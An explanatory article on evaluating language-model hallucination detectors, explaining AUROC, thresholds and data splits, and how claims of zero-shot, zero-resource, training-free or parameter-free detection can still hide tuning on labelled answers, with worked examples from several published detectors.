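# Zero-shot and parameter-free hallucination detectors: how to tell whether an evaluation was free of tuning

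## How a hallucination detector is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or has no basis in the material the model should have relied on. A hallucination detector scores how likely a model's answer is to be false or unsupported, so that a system can withhold the riskiest answers or send them to a human reviewer.

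Many papers describe their detectors as zero-shot, training-free or parameter-free. The researchers may still have adjusted the detector to the questions used to test it, though readers can easily take these terms to rule that out. Checking this requires looking at how the researchers ran the experiment, which has much the same parts from paper to paper.

### False answers and unsupported answers

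The word "hallucination" covers two faults. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that departs from the user's input.

Hallucination and factual error are separate faults, and an answer can have either without the other. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. The paper also describes a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false because it is out of date, but the paper does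 not count it as a hallucination, since it agrees with everything the model had access to.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, count any nonfactual content, which would include the Tokyo answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on a narrower category they call confabulation, which covers claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a wrong one on the next, under identical instructions. The definition excludes misconceptions that the model repeats every time.

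The definition of hallucination determines which answers count as errors, so the same detector can do well under one definition and badly under another. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used.

### One question from prompt to score

Farquhar and colleagues asked the model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" The model answered Portugal. The question comes from a public dataset, which also gives Portugal as the reference answer. The two answers match, so the model's answer gets the label "correct".

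The paper's detector works without the reference answer. It draws several more answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. Every extra answer named Portugal, so the hallucination risk score was low. For the question "What is the function of the stard10 protein?", the model described a regulator of a cell-signalling pathway, while the reference describes a protein that transfers lipids. The extra answers were about the cell's skeleton, genetic recombination and the breakdown of fats, so the score was high, as it should be for a wrong answer.

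A detector's score does not always agree with the label. For example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered 1 October 1998, and the reference answer was 1998. Some of the repeated answers gave the full date and others only the year. The detector treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the correct answer as a hallucination.

An evaluation repeats this over a whole dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of published detectors, used 3,610 questions from real Google searches and two other datasets of similar size. For each question, the model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The low-temperature answer is the one being tested, and the other ten are for detectors that compare answers with one another.

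With thousands of answers, researchers seldom label all of them by hand. Some measure each answer's word overlap with the reference and count the answer as hallucinated if the overlap falls below a cut-off. Others have a second language model compare the answer with the reference. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 16 detectors and 17 datasets, gives such a model the question, the acceptable answers, any known wrong answers and the answer under test. The model labels the answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. For example, "It was written by Shakespeare" counts as correct when the reference for "Who wrote Hamlet?" is "William Shakespeare". *OpenHalDet* leaves abstentions out of the scoring. The choice of labelling method can change which detector ranks first, but in every case the evaluation measures how well a detector's scores predict the labels.

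### What a detector has to work with

Detectors draw on four main sources of evidence.

- **Agreement among repeated answers.** Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model's answers tend to agree on facts it absorbed in training and to diverge on details it invents.
- **Token probabilities.** In their example, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" may put a high probability on "footballer", while after "John Smith is a" it may spread the probability thinly over many words, which makes a false continuation more likely.
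- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers that each layer of the network computes while the model writes its answer, and a detector can search them for patterns that accompany errors.
- **The verdict of a prompted judge model.** Researchers show a question and a proposed answer to a language model, which may be the same one that wrote the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct.

A judge model can therefore be used twice in one experiment, once to produce the labels and once as a detector. Only the labeling judge is given the reference answer, because no reference exists when a detector is in real use.

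The evidence a detector can use depends on its access to the model. A black-box detector needs only the model's output text, so it works with commercial systems that expose nothing else. A gray-box detector also needs token probabilities. A white-box detector needs activations or other internal signals, so in practice it usually requires a model with public weights. Manakul and colleagues drew these distinctions in 2023, and Li and colleagues use them too.

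Bouchard and Chauhan, however, call token-probability methods white-box, and so do Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), who compare 46 detectors in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Methods labelled "white-box" in two papers may therefore require quite different access to the model. Judge models are also hard to classify. A judge that returns a written verdict needs only text, but Li and colleagues place their judge among the gray-box methods because it uses the probability the model assigns to its own verdict.

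More access to a model does not guarantee a better detector. Li and colleagues compared methods on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, using AUROC, the field's standard measure. Gray-box methods averaged 0.665, black-box methods 0.661 and white-box methods 0.659.

### AUROC by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means that every hallucinated answer scores higher than every correct one. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

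Suppose a test has six answers. Three are hallucinated, and the detector gives them scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Three are correct, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Each hallucinated answer can be paired with each correct one, which makes nine pairs:

| | Correct, 0.7 | Correct, 0.3 | Correct, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated, 0.9** | right order | right order | right order |
| **Hallucinated, 0.6** | wrong order | right order | right order |
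| **Hallucinated, 0.4** | wrong order | right order | right order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Ties are common for some detectors, such as Bouchard and Chauhan's judge model, which can return only 0, 0.5 or 1.

The longer name comes from a graph. A threshold is the score above which a detector flags an answer as hallucinated. The threshold starts so high that the detector flags nothing, and is then lowered step by step. Each step adds a point to the graph, with the share of hallucinated answers flagged so far on the vertical axis and the share of correct answers flagged by mistake on the horizontal axis. In the example, the line climbs to one third when the threshold passes 0.9, moves right by a third at 0.7, climbs to the top at 0.6 and 0.4, and then runs right along the top. The area beneath it is 1/9 + 3/9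 + 3/9, which is 7/9 again. The two values match because the area is equivalent to the Wilcoxon U statistic, an older measure computed from ranks. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts that Hanley and McNeil showed this equivalence in 1982.

In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, the detector in the fado example averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model. A simpler measure, which doesn't account for different wordings with the same meaning, reached 0.69.

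### Measures that need a threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six scores in the example leaves it at 0.78. Because it covers every possible threshold, nobody has to choose a cutoff for "suspicious."

A working system does have to decide, and so does anyone who wants to report accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of all answers that the detector sorts correctly. F1 combines two other quantities: precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. The formula is

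F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

None of these can be computed until each score has become a verdict. The same six scores give very different results depending on the threshold:

| Threshold | Scores flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

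The detector is the same in every row, but F1 ranges from 0.50 to 0.86. A researcher who chose the 0.35 threshold after looking at the labels could report an F1 of 0.86 without improving the detector.

Accuracy can also be high for a useless detector. If nine answers in ten are correct, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.9, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every score is tied. F1 changes with the class that researchers count as positive. Li and colleagues count hallucinated answers as positive, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan count correct ones, and Bouchard and Chauhan's convention would change the 0.86 in the last row to 0.80. These are good reasons to lead with AUROC, as most of the studies named here do, although it doesn't measure how a detector will behave at the threshold a user sets.

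### Training, development and test data

Machine-learning researchers divide their questions into portions with separate uses so that the threshold does not come from the test labels.

Researchers use training data to fit weights, the numbers inside a model or classifier that an algorithm adjusts automatically. They use development data, which many papers call validation data, to choose settings. A setting (or hyperparameter) is any choice that affects the detector's score or verdict, such as the threshold, the wording of a prompt or the number of repeated answers. Tuning means choosing a setting by comparing results on data, whether a program runs the comparison or a researcher tries a few variants by hand. Researchers use test data for the final measurement, after they have made all these choices.

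Li and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 into these three portions, with the same proportion of hallucinated answers in each. Agnimo and colleagues use two portions, with 1,000 questions for training and about 2,000 for evaluation, and only detectors that need fitting or background statistics use the training portion. Bouchard and Chauhan divide the data into five parts and hold out each part in turn. They choose the threshold with the best F1 on a tuning set, compute F1 on the held-out part, and average the five results. They disclose this tuning, and no threshold is scored on the answers used to tune it.

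A detector that fits no weights needs no training data, and a study that reports only AUROC needs no threshold, but researchers may still have other settings to choose. Suppose a detector uses activations from a single layer of the network, and the researchers compute AUROC on the test questions for each of 32 layers and publish the best result. They have trained nothing and set no threshold, but they have used the test data as development data. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the researchers chose the layer this way or fixed it in advance. Whether the result counts as untuned therefore depends on what the researchers did before the final run.

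## What zero-shot, zero-resource, training-free and parameter-free each rule out

Terms such as "zero-shot" and "training-free" refer to different stages of the work, and five questions separate them.

- Does the detector consult outside knowledge when it checks an answer? A zero-resource detector does not use a database, a web search or any other external source.
- Did anyone fit weights for the detection task? A training-free detector has no such weights.
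- Did anyone use answer labels? A label-free detector uses none at any stage of its construction.
- Did anyone choose settings for the model or data at hand? A parameter-free detector has no setting that calls for such a choice, but many authors use the term loosely to mean training-free.
- Had the system met the task before? A zero-shot detector has had no labelled examples of the target task. Authors differ on whether it may have trained on other tasks or datasets.

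The answers are largely independent of one another. A detector trained on thousands of labelled answers is still zero-resource if it looks nothing up when in use. A detector with no fitted weights may still have a tuned setting, as in the earlier example of the 32 layers. "Zero-shot", "zero-resource", "training-free" and the loose sense of "parameter-free" all allow this.

### Where the terms come from

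"Zero-shot" comes from image recognition. A program trained on photographs of horses and tigers, but not zebras, may still recognise a zebra from a description such as "striped, with hooves". Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) compared such methods in *Zero-Shot Learning*. They require that the training and test classes do not overlap, and they object to tuning settings on the test classes or extracting image features with a network already trained on them. Their rules allow any amount of training and tuning on other classes.

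With language models, "zero-shot" acquired a second meaning, which is that the user gives the model an instruction but no worked examples. Papers on hallucination detection use both meanings. The original meaning fits only loosely, because the two classes, correct and hallucinated, are the same across datasets. Only the kind of question or text can be new to a zero-shot detector.

Manakul and colleagues put "zero-resource" in the title of their 2023 paper on SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's repeated answers to the same prompt instead of looking up facts. Bouchard and Chauhan define the term as having no access to source content, ground-truth texts or the internet. This condition limits what a detector can use when checking an answer, but doesn't restrict how researchers built it.

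The term "parameter-free" comes from optimization, the study of methods for finding the lowest point of a function. Gradient descent does this by taking repeated steps downhill, and someone has to set the step size. For one standard class of problems, the best step size is D / (G√T), where D is the distance from the starting point to the solution, G is a limit on how steep the function gets and T is the number of steps. The error is then at most DG/√T. Using a step size c times the best one multiplies this bound by (c + 1/c)/2, so a step size 100 times too large or too small makes the bound about 50 times larger. Nobody knows D in advance, so people usually try several step sizes and compare the results. A parameter-free method adapts to D as it runs, although someone may still have to supply G.

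Khaled and Jin (2024), in *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization*, define the related term "tuning-free". The algorithm receives only loose lower and upper bounds on each quantity that matters, such as D. It is a tuning-free version of another method if its error is at most that of the other method with the best possible tuning, multiplied by a small factor. This factor may grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps and of the ratio between the bounds. If the bounds on D are 0.01 and 100, the ratio is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is 9.2. A ratio of a million would raise the logarithm only to 13.8, so an algorithm that meets the definition loses little accuracy when the bounds are loose. Khaled and Jin also prove that no algorithm can meet the definition for certain classes of problem, so anyone who claims that an algorithm is tuning-free has to demonstrate it.

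Much of this would apply to detectors. A paper making a comparable claim would state what information fixes the settings, such as the number of layers in the model, and which models and datasets the claim covers. It would then compare the detector with its own best-tuned version. If the rule "use the middle layer" gave an AUROC of 0.74 wherever the best layer gave 0.76, the rule would lose only 0.02 and the claim would be fair. Finding the best layer requires test labels, but that is fine as long as the reported score is the 0.74. A margin in AUROC would make more sense than a logarithmic factor, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The evidence would come from a limited number of datasets instead of a proof.

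This standard applies to the method, so even a method that falls far short of it can be evaluated without tuning. If a researcher fixes the layer before seeing any test label, the evaluation is sound even if the layer turns out to be a bad choice.

### A formula with nothing to set

*TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes its detector as both training-free and parameter-free. The detector works on diffusion language models, which start with an answer made up of blanks and fill in a few at each step, in any order. At every step the model has a probability distribution over tokens for each position, and the entropy of that distribution is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. For each step, TRE adds up the entropies at the positions the model fills in, then multiplies the sum by the step's number divided by the total number of steps. The score is the total across all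 steps, and a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. An answer written in four steps with entropy sums of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 scores 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 2.0, or 2.225.

The formula has nothing for the user to set, but Weng and colleagues used labeled answers to choose it. They compared hallucinated answers with correct ones to find which tokens and steps best separate the two. The curves that support their weighting of late steps come from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two of the three question sets they then used to evaluate the detector.

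Their tests of alternatives indicate which of these choices mattered. With the model LLaDA on TriviaQA, TRE has an AUROC of 0.822. Giving every step the same weight lowers this to 0.811, and two other schemes that favour late steps come within 0.002 of the original. The weighting would do well by Khaled and Jin's standard, since a user would be unlikely to choose a bad one. The choice of tokens can matter much more. If the detector uses tokens that the model filled in at earlier steps, the AUROC falls to 0.539 on TriviaQA, barely above chance, although it is 0.840 on HotpotQA.

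The main results also vary by dataset. TRE beats TraceDet, a trained detector for diffusion models, in seven of eight comparisons on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but in only one of four on CommonsenseQA. The formula may suit the first two datasets because they inspired it, or the signal may work less well on multiple-choice questions, which make up CommonsenseQA.

### A trained detector under the name "zero-source"

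*Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition than zero-resource. Its detector, HCPD, receives only a question and an answer, without token probabilities, activations, repeated answers from the model under test or reference texts. It is meant for an auditor, such as a news agency, that must judge a text without knowing which model wrote it.

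HCPD gives a language model, Qwen-2.5-7b, a long prompt that lists five general criteria: factual, logical, semantic, temporal and social. From these the model derives criteria for the case at hand, weights them and scores the answer from 1 to 10, where 10 means fully reliable. HCPD averages the scores from five such runs. In one example, the answer to be checked placed the 1948 Winter Olympics in Norway. The model put 60% of the weight on factual grounding, correctly placed the games in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and gave the answer a score of 1.

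A prompt alone would involve no training. Yang and colleagues, however, went on to train the Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. They took questions from standard benchmarks, which supply reference answers that people have verified, and had another model write nine answers to each question. BLEURT, a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, compared each answer with the reference and returned a similarity, normally between 0 and 1. The researchers turned this into a target score:

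target = 10 × similarity, rounded down and kept between 1 and 10.

The reward for a score is then

reward = 1 − |score − target| / 9.

An answer with a similarity of 0.83 has a target of 8. A score of 8 earns the full reward of 1, and a score of 5 earns 0.67.

The evaluation uses BLEURT again, counting an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference is above 0.5 and as hallucinated if it is below. The training target is therefore a finer version of the test label. Apart from answers exactly on the boundary, a target of 5 or more corresponds to "correct" and a target of 4 or less to "hallucinated".

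HCPD is zero-source when in use, but it is neither training-free nor label-free. Yang and colleagues say that its training needs no annotated hallucination data, and nobody marked the individual answers by hand. But BLEURT graded every training answer against human-verified references, as it later graded every test answer.

The researchers kept training and test questions separate, in a ratio of three to one, and averaged the results over five random splits. But HCPD was still trained on questions from the same dataset, labelled with the same method, and most of its advantage comes from that training. On Llama-3.1-8b's answers to TriviaQA questions, a simple self-evaluation prompt had an AUROC of 0.561. HCPD's prompt had an AUROC of 0.665 without training and 0.863 with it.

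Several detectors that fit no weights did better than the untrained HCPD in the same comparison. Perplexity, which is based on token probabilities, reached 0.806, and semantic entropy, an earlier version of the detector in the fado example, reached 0.787. Both need access that HCPD doesn't, so an auditor who has only the text can't use them. A reader who took "zero-source" to mean untrained would credit the prompt with a result that depended on reinforcement learning.

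Part of the gain may also come from HCPD learning to predict BLEURT. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment using DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to provide both rewards and labels. HCPD's AUROC was then 0.804, against 0.800 for SAPLMA, a trained detector that uses activations. With BLEURT, the figures had been 0.863 and 0.785. They also tested an HCPD trained on TriviaQA on continuations of Wikipedia articles, again with labels from DeepSeek-V3. It reached 0.744, against 0.742 for perplexity. HCPD came first each time, but its leads with DeepSeek-V3 labels were too small to mean much.

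Some settings also differ between experiments. The learning rate was twice as high for answers by Llama-3.1-8b as for answers by Qwen-3-8b. A penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original was 0.05 for three of the eight combinations of model and dataset and 0.04 for the others. Yang and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no development set, so readers cannot tell which results they used to choose these values.

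### Two detectors called zero-shot

*HuDEx* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-shot" in something like its original sense. The researchers added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 8B and trained them on more than 80,000 labelled examples from two dialogue datasets, a set of factual claims and a set of questions and answers. Two of these four datasets are parts of the HaluEval benchmark. For the zero-shot test, the researchers used two other parts of HaluEval, one of document summaries and one of ChatGPT's replies to real users.

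HuDEx classified 77.9% of the summaries correctly, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o. On the replies to users, it classified 72.6% correctly, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o. HuDEx was not trained on these kinds of text, so the results help show how well its training transfers, though the test is mild because the texts come from the same benchmark as its training data. The results are not evidence about how a detector without training would perform.

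*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of answers that a model writes after calling an external tool, such as a weather service. In this paper, "zero-shot" means that a general-purpose model receives the whole exchange and instructions but no labelled examples, and its weights stay fixed. The few-shot condition adds five examples.

The instructions for GPT-4o nevertheless contain a good deal of information about the dataset, including definitions of its error types and rules for marking the faulty words. One type, "missing tool", includes offers to do something no available tool can do, such as booking a restaurant. Ivanov and colleagues created many of these errors by adding a sentence to the end of a correct answer, and the prompt includes the hint that an unsolicited offer is almost always in the final sentence. GPT-4o located errors of this type with an F1 of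 0.775, compared with 0.510 for answers that contradict the tool. A whole added sentence is easier to mark than a single wrong number, so the hint may explain only part of the difference.

The five examples made little difference. In Ivanov and colleagues' table, the average F1 for locating errors changes by no more than 0.02 for any of the three models, although they describe a sharp drop in the few-shot condition. The instructions may already have conveyed most of what the examples could, since a prompt without examples can still contain what its writers learned from the data.

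ToolHACE also shows that a detector can be zero-shot without being zero-resource. The detector has to compare the answer with the tool's output, which is source content, so it would not count as zero-resource under Bouchard and Chauhan's definition.

### Tuned weights in a zero-resource toolkit

Bouchard and Chauhan's own toolkit, uqlm, shows the reverse combination. All its scorers are zero-resource, and many need no labels to produce a score. One computes the share of repeated answers that match the original word for word. Others use models that outside researchers had already trained, including BLEURT, which was trained on human judgements of similarity. "Training-free" in such cases means that nobody fitted weights for detecting hallucinations, even though the detector has trained parts.

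The toolkit can also combine the scorers into a weighted average. If one scorer gives an answer a confidence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, equal weights produce 0.70, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce 0.82. The user supplies a set of graded answers, and a program searches for the weights with the best AUROC or F1 on them. The combined detector remains zero-resource because it doesn't look anything up, but its weights depend on the graded answers.

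Bouchard and Chauhan call this tuning. They also tried logistic regression, which most researchers would call training, but dropped it because most single scorers did better. Both procedures use graded answers to find a weight for each scorer, so the distinction between tuning and training is partly convention. The benefit of the tuned weights was uneven, with the weighted average ranking first or second by AUROC on four of six benchmarks.

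The table sets out how these detectors answer the five questions.

| Detector and the term for it | Outside knowledge in use | Fitted weights | Answer labels | Settings chosen for the data | Earlier contact with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRE, "parameter-free" (Weng and colleagues) | None | None | Yes, in designing the formula | Formula based partly on two of the three test datasets | None |
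| HCPD, "zero-source" (Yang and colleagues) | None | Yes, in a language model | Yes, from BLEURT | Learning rate and penalty vary by model or dataset | Training questions from the same dataset |
| HuDEx on new datasets, "zero-shot" (Lee and colleagues) | None | Yes, added to a language model | Yes, from other datasets | Prompt depends on whether the dataset supplies background knowledge | Same task on other datasets |
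| GPT-4o on ToolHACE, "zero-shot" (Ivanov and colleagues) | Tool output | None | No labelled examples | Prompt written for this dataset | No examples in the prompt |
| Single uqlm scorer, "zero-resource" (Bouchard and Chauhan) | None | None | Only to set a threshold for F1 | Only the threshold for F1 | None |
| Weighted uqlm average, "zero-resource" (Bouchard and Chauhan) | None | One per scorer | Yes, from graded answers | Weights and threshold | Graded answers from the same dataset |

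### The lenient reading and the strict one

On a lenient reading, a detector without fitted weights should count as untuned, because fitted weights are what matter to users. A company that wants to check its chatbot's answers needs to know whether it must collect labelled answers and pay for training, then do both again when it changes models. TRE requires neither, regardless of how Weng and colleagues arrived at the formula.

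Trained detectors can also fail badly outside their training conditions. Yang and colleagues tested TSV, which learns to shift a model's activations so that correct and hallucinated answers separate. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.798 for answers by Llama-3.1-8b, the model it was trained on, and 0.599 for answers by Qwen-3-8b. Detectors without fitted weights avoid this particular risk.

Supporters of this reading can add that a setting holds very little information. Choosing one of 32 layers takes five bits (2⁵ = 32), and the labels can influence the detector only through those bits. A large set of fitted weights can fit far more of a dataset's peculiarities. Researchers also always use prior knowledge when they design a detector. They know that entropy and disagreement between answers are useful signals because earlier studies tested them against labelled data.

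Even a few bits of tuning can change a detector's score a lot. Weng and colleagues considered four options for which tokens to use, a two-bit choice, and the AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.539 to 0.822 depending on the option.

On the strict reading, using labels to choose any setting is a form of supervision. The best argument for this reading is that a user without labels cannot repeat the choice. If researchers use labelled answers to find the best layer of one model, someone using another model has to find a layer again without labels to check it. The published score therefore depends on labels that the user doesn't have. The rules of Xian and colleagues also support the strict reading, since they treat tuning on the test classes as a breach of the zero-shot condition even when it fits no weights. So does the case of uqlm, where either a search program or logistic regression can use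 the same graded answers.

The strict reading would disqualify almost every published detector, since somebody has usually tried the idea on labelled answers first. A workable version depends on where the labels came from. If researchers choose a formula using labelled answers from TriviaQA and then keep it fixed, the choice may well give them an unfair advantage on TriviaQA, but not on an unrelated dataset.

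The lenient reading is adequate for deciding what is needed to set up a detector. Interpreting a reported score as evidence requires the workable version of the strict reading. HCPD does not count as untuned on either reading. TRE counts as untuned on the lenient reading, but its results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA do not on the strict one, because labelled answers from those datasets helped to shape the formula. A single uqlm scorer judged by AUROC comes close to being untuned on both readings. It needs no threshold, and Bouchard and Chauhan took the language model that checks for contradictions from earlier work. They drew 15 repeated answers per question to make the comparison between scorers more robust, and suggest that users can manage with fewer.

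## How to list every setting a detector depends on

A paper's list of hyperparameters may leave out choices that affect the results. A reader can find them all by following one question through the detector, from prompt to verdict, and noting every point where another researcher could have chosen differently. The list is complete when someone else could use it to reproduce the same scores.

The four detectors below fit no weights for detecting hallucinations, yet each of them has many settings.

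### SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages about people, written by GPT-3 in the style of Wikipedia. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. One version of the detector uses an entailment model, which is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It works as follows:

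1. GPT-3 writes the passage to be checked at temperature 0, using beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable.
2. GPT-3 writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. The entailment model compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others. The model is DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on MNLI, a labelled dataset of sentence pairs.
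4. The model produces a raw number, called a logit, for each of its three classes. The detector drops the neutral class and computes P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)), where z_c and z_e are the logits for contradiction and entailment.
5. The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the 20 passages. A whole passage gets the average score of its sentences.

Step 4 leaves out the neutral class, a choice that is easy to miss. Manakul and colleagues note that their formula keeps the result between 0 and 1, but the usual formula with all three classes does too. Suppose a sampled passage never mentions the fact in question, and the logits are 1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. The probability of contradiction is 0.73 without the neutral class and 0.11 with it.

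Manakul and colleagues don't explain why they drew 20 passages or chose this entailment model. They show that drawing more passages improves results, with diminishing gains, but they measured this on the same 238 passages they used for the main results.

The version of the detector is also a setting. Manakul and colleagues compared five versions by how closely their ranking of the passages matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The weakest scored 0.56, the entailment version 0.74 and a version with a prompted judge 0.78. Another version, based on how often words recur across the samples, had ten variants that scored between 0.39 and 0.66. The variant in the main results scored 0.65, so the researchers didn't just report the highest score on this measure. But anyone who uses this comparison to pick a version is relying on the labels of those 238 passages.

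*SelfCheck-Eval*, another zero-resource framework, also has a part based on word frequencies, which adds 1 to every word count and treats two words as similar if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Both numbers belong on the list, even though they stay the same in every experiment.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' detector, from the earlier fado example, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) had already described these three stages.

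For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues draw ten samples at temperature 1. At each step the model may choose only among the 50 most probable tokens, and only among those that together make up 90% of the probability. They draw the answer under test separately, at temperature 0.1. They say the method isn't particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, and cite a supplementary analysis for the choice of ten samples.

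Two answers belong to the same group, or cluster, if each entails the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 checks this using a fixed prompt. To save time, the detector compares a new answer with only the first member of each existing cluster. The order of the answers is therefore also a setting, because it can change the clusters when GPT-3.5's judgements are inconsistent. For example, if GPT-3.5 matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the order A, B, C produces two clusters, while B, A, C produces one.

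The score is the entropy over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C),

where P(C) is the probability of cluster C and the sum covers all clusters. In the standard version, P(C) comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the cluster, rescaled so that the clusters add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the length of each answer, so that long answers don't look improbable merely because they are long. They say that this helped in preliminary experiments but has little theoretical justification. A simpler version, called discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the share of answers in each cluster.

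Suppose that six of ten answers name Paris, three name Lyon and one names "the Lyon area". If the entailment model treats these as three meanings, the discrete version gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

A more lenient entailment model might merge the two smaller clusters, which gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.67.

The language model's answers are the same in both cases. Suppose the answers to a second question split evenly between two meanings, for an entropy of 0.69. The strict entailment model ranks the Paris question as riskier than the second question, and the lenient model ranks it as less risky. If one of the two tested answers is correct and the other is hallucinated, the choice of entailment model changes the AUROC. The base of the logarithm matters less. With base 2, the Paris question's entropies would be 1.30 and 0.97,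 in the same order, but a threshold set for natural logarithms would no longer fit.

Labels played a part in how Farquhar and colleagues chose their entailment models. They chose GPT-3.5 for short answers partly because it agreed with human raters and partly because it led to good detection. For biographies written by GPT-4, they switched to DeBERTa because it had a higher AUROC on training data. They also relaxed the rule so that entailment in one direction is enough if neither answer contradicts the other. They call the method unsupervised because it doesn't need labelled examples of confabulations. That is accurate for running the finished detector, but computing the AUROC used to choose DeBERTa requires answer labels. Choosing a model on training data is good practice, although the main paper doesn't specify which claims made up that data. The biography dataset has only 150 claims, 45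 of them false.

The biography version has further settings. A language model writes six questions for each claim, and GPT-4 answers each question three times. The detector adds the original claim to each set of answers, computes the entropy and averages it over the six questions. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so the researchers added a rule that treats the entropy as maximal if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". Someone could write such a rule after reading the model's outputs without seeing a label, so a list of settings should record what kind of data each choice relied on.

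### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compare the model's activations instead of its text. Their detector, EigenScore, draws ten answers at temperature 0.5. For each answer it takes the activations at the last token in the middle layer, which form a long list of numbers, or vector. It centres each vector by subtracting the average of its own entries, then builds a 10 × 10 matrix that records how similar each pair of vectors is. The researchers call this the covariance matrix, Σ. The score is

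EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K),

where K is the number of answers, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant. The λs are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which show how far the vectors spread in independent directions, and the determinant is their product. Similar answers leave most eigenvalues near zero and produce a low score. Varied answers produce a high one.

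The constant α is needed because identical answers make some eigenvalues exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.001. They don't explain this value or report any alternatives, although it has a large effect on the score. In one of their examples, the model was asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, and it answered the Detroit Red Wings in every sample. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Because the answers were identical, one eigenvalue was 5.235 and the other nine were 0.001. The resulting score was very low, at −2.63, so the detector missed the error.

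The formula also doesn't specify the base of its logarithms. The printed score in this example, (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63, matches base 10. Natural logarithms, which many readers would assume, would give −6.05. The ranking would be the same, but Chen and colleagues also give a threshold of −1.74 for turning scores into verdicts. Someone who applied that threshold to scores computed with natural logarithms would flag none of the examples in the paper.

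In those examples, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 equals the number of differently worded answers. "Small intestine" and "the small intestine" count as two. Each exact repeat adds an eigenvalue of 0.001, which contributes −0.3 to the score, so the score depends heavily on how many answers are word-for-word repeats. A larger α would weaken this effect and can change the ranking. A question about where the body absorbs iron scored −1.40, and one about a book series −1.41. With α at 0.1, the printed eigenvalues would give −0.60 and −0.55, which reverses the order. This swap would leave AUROC unchanged because both answers were wrong, but a larger α could also reverse the order of a right and a wrong answer.

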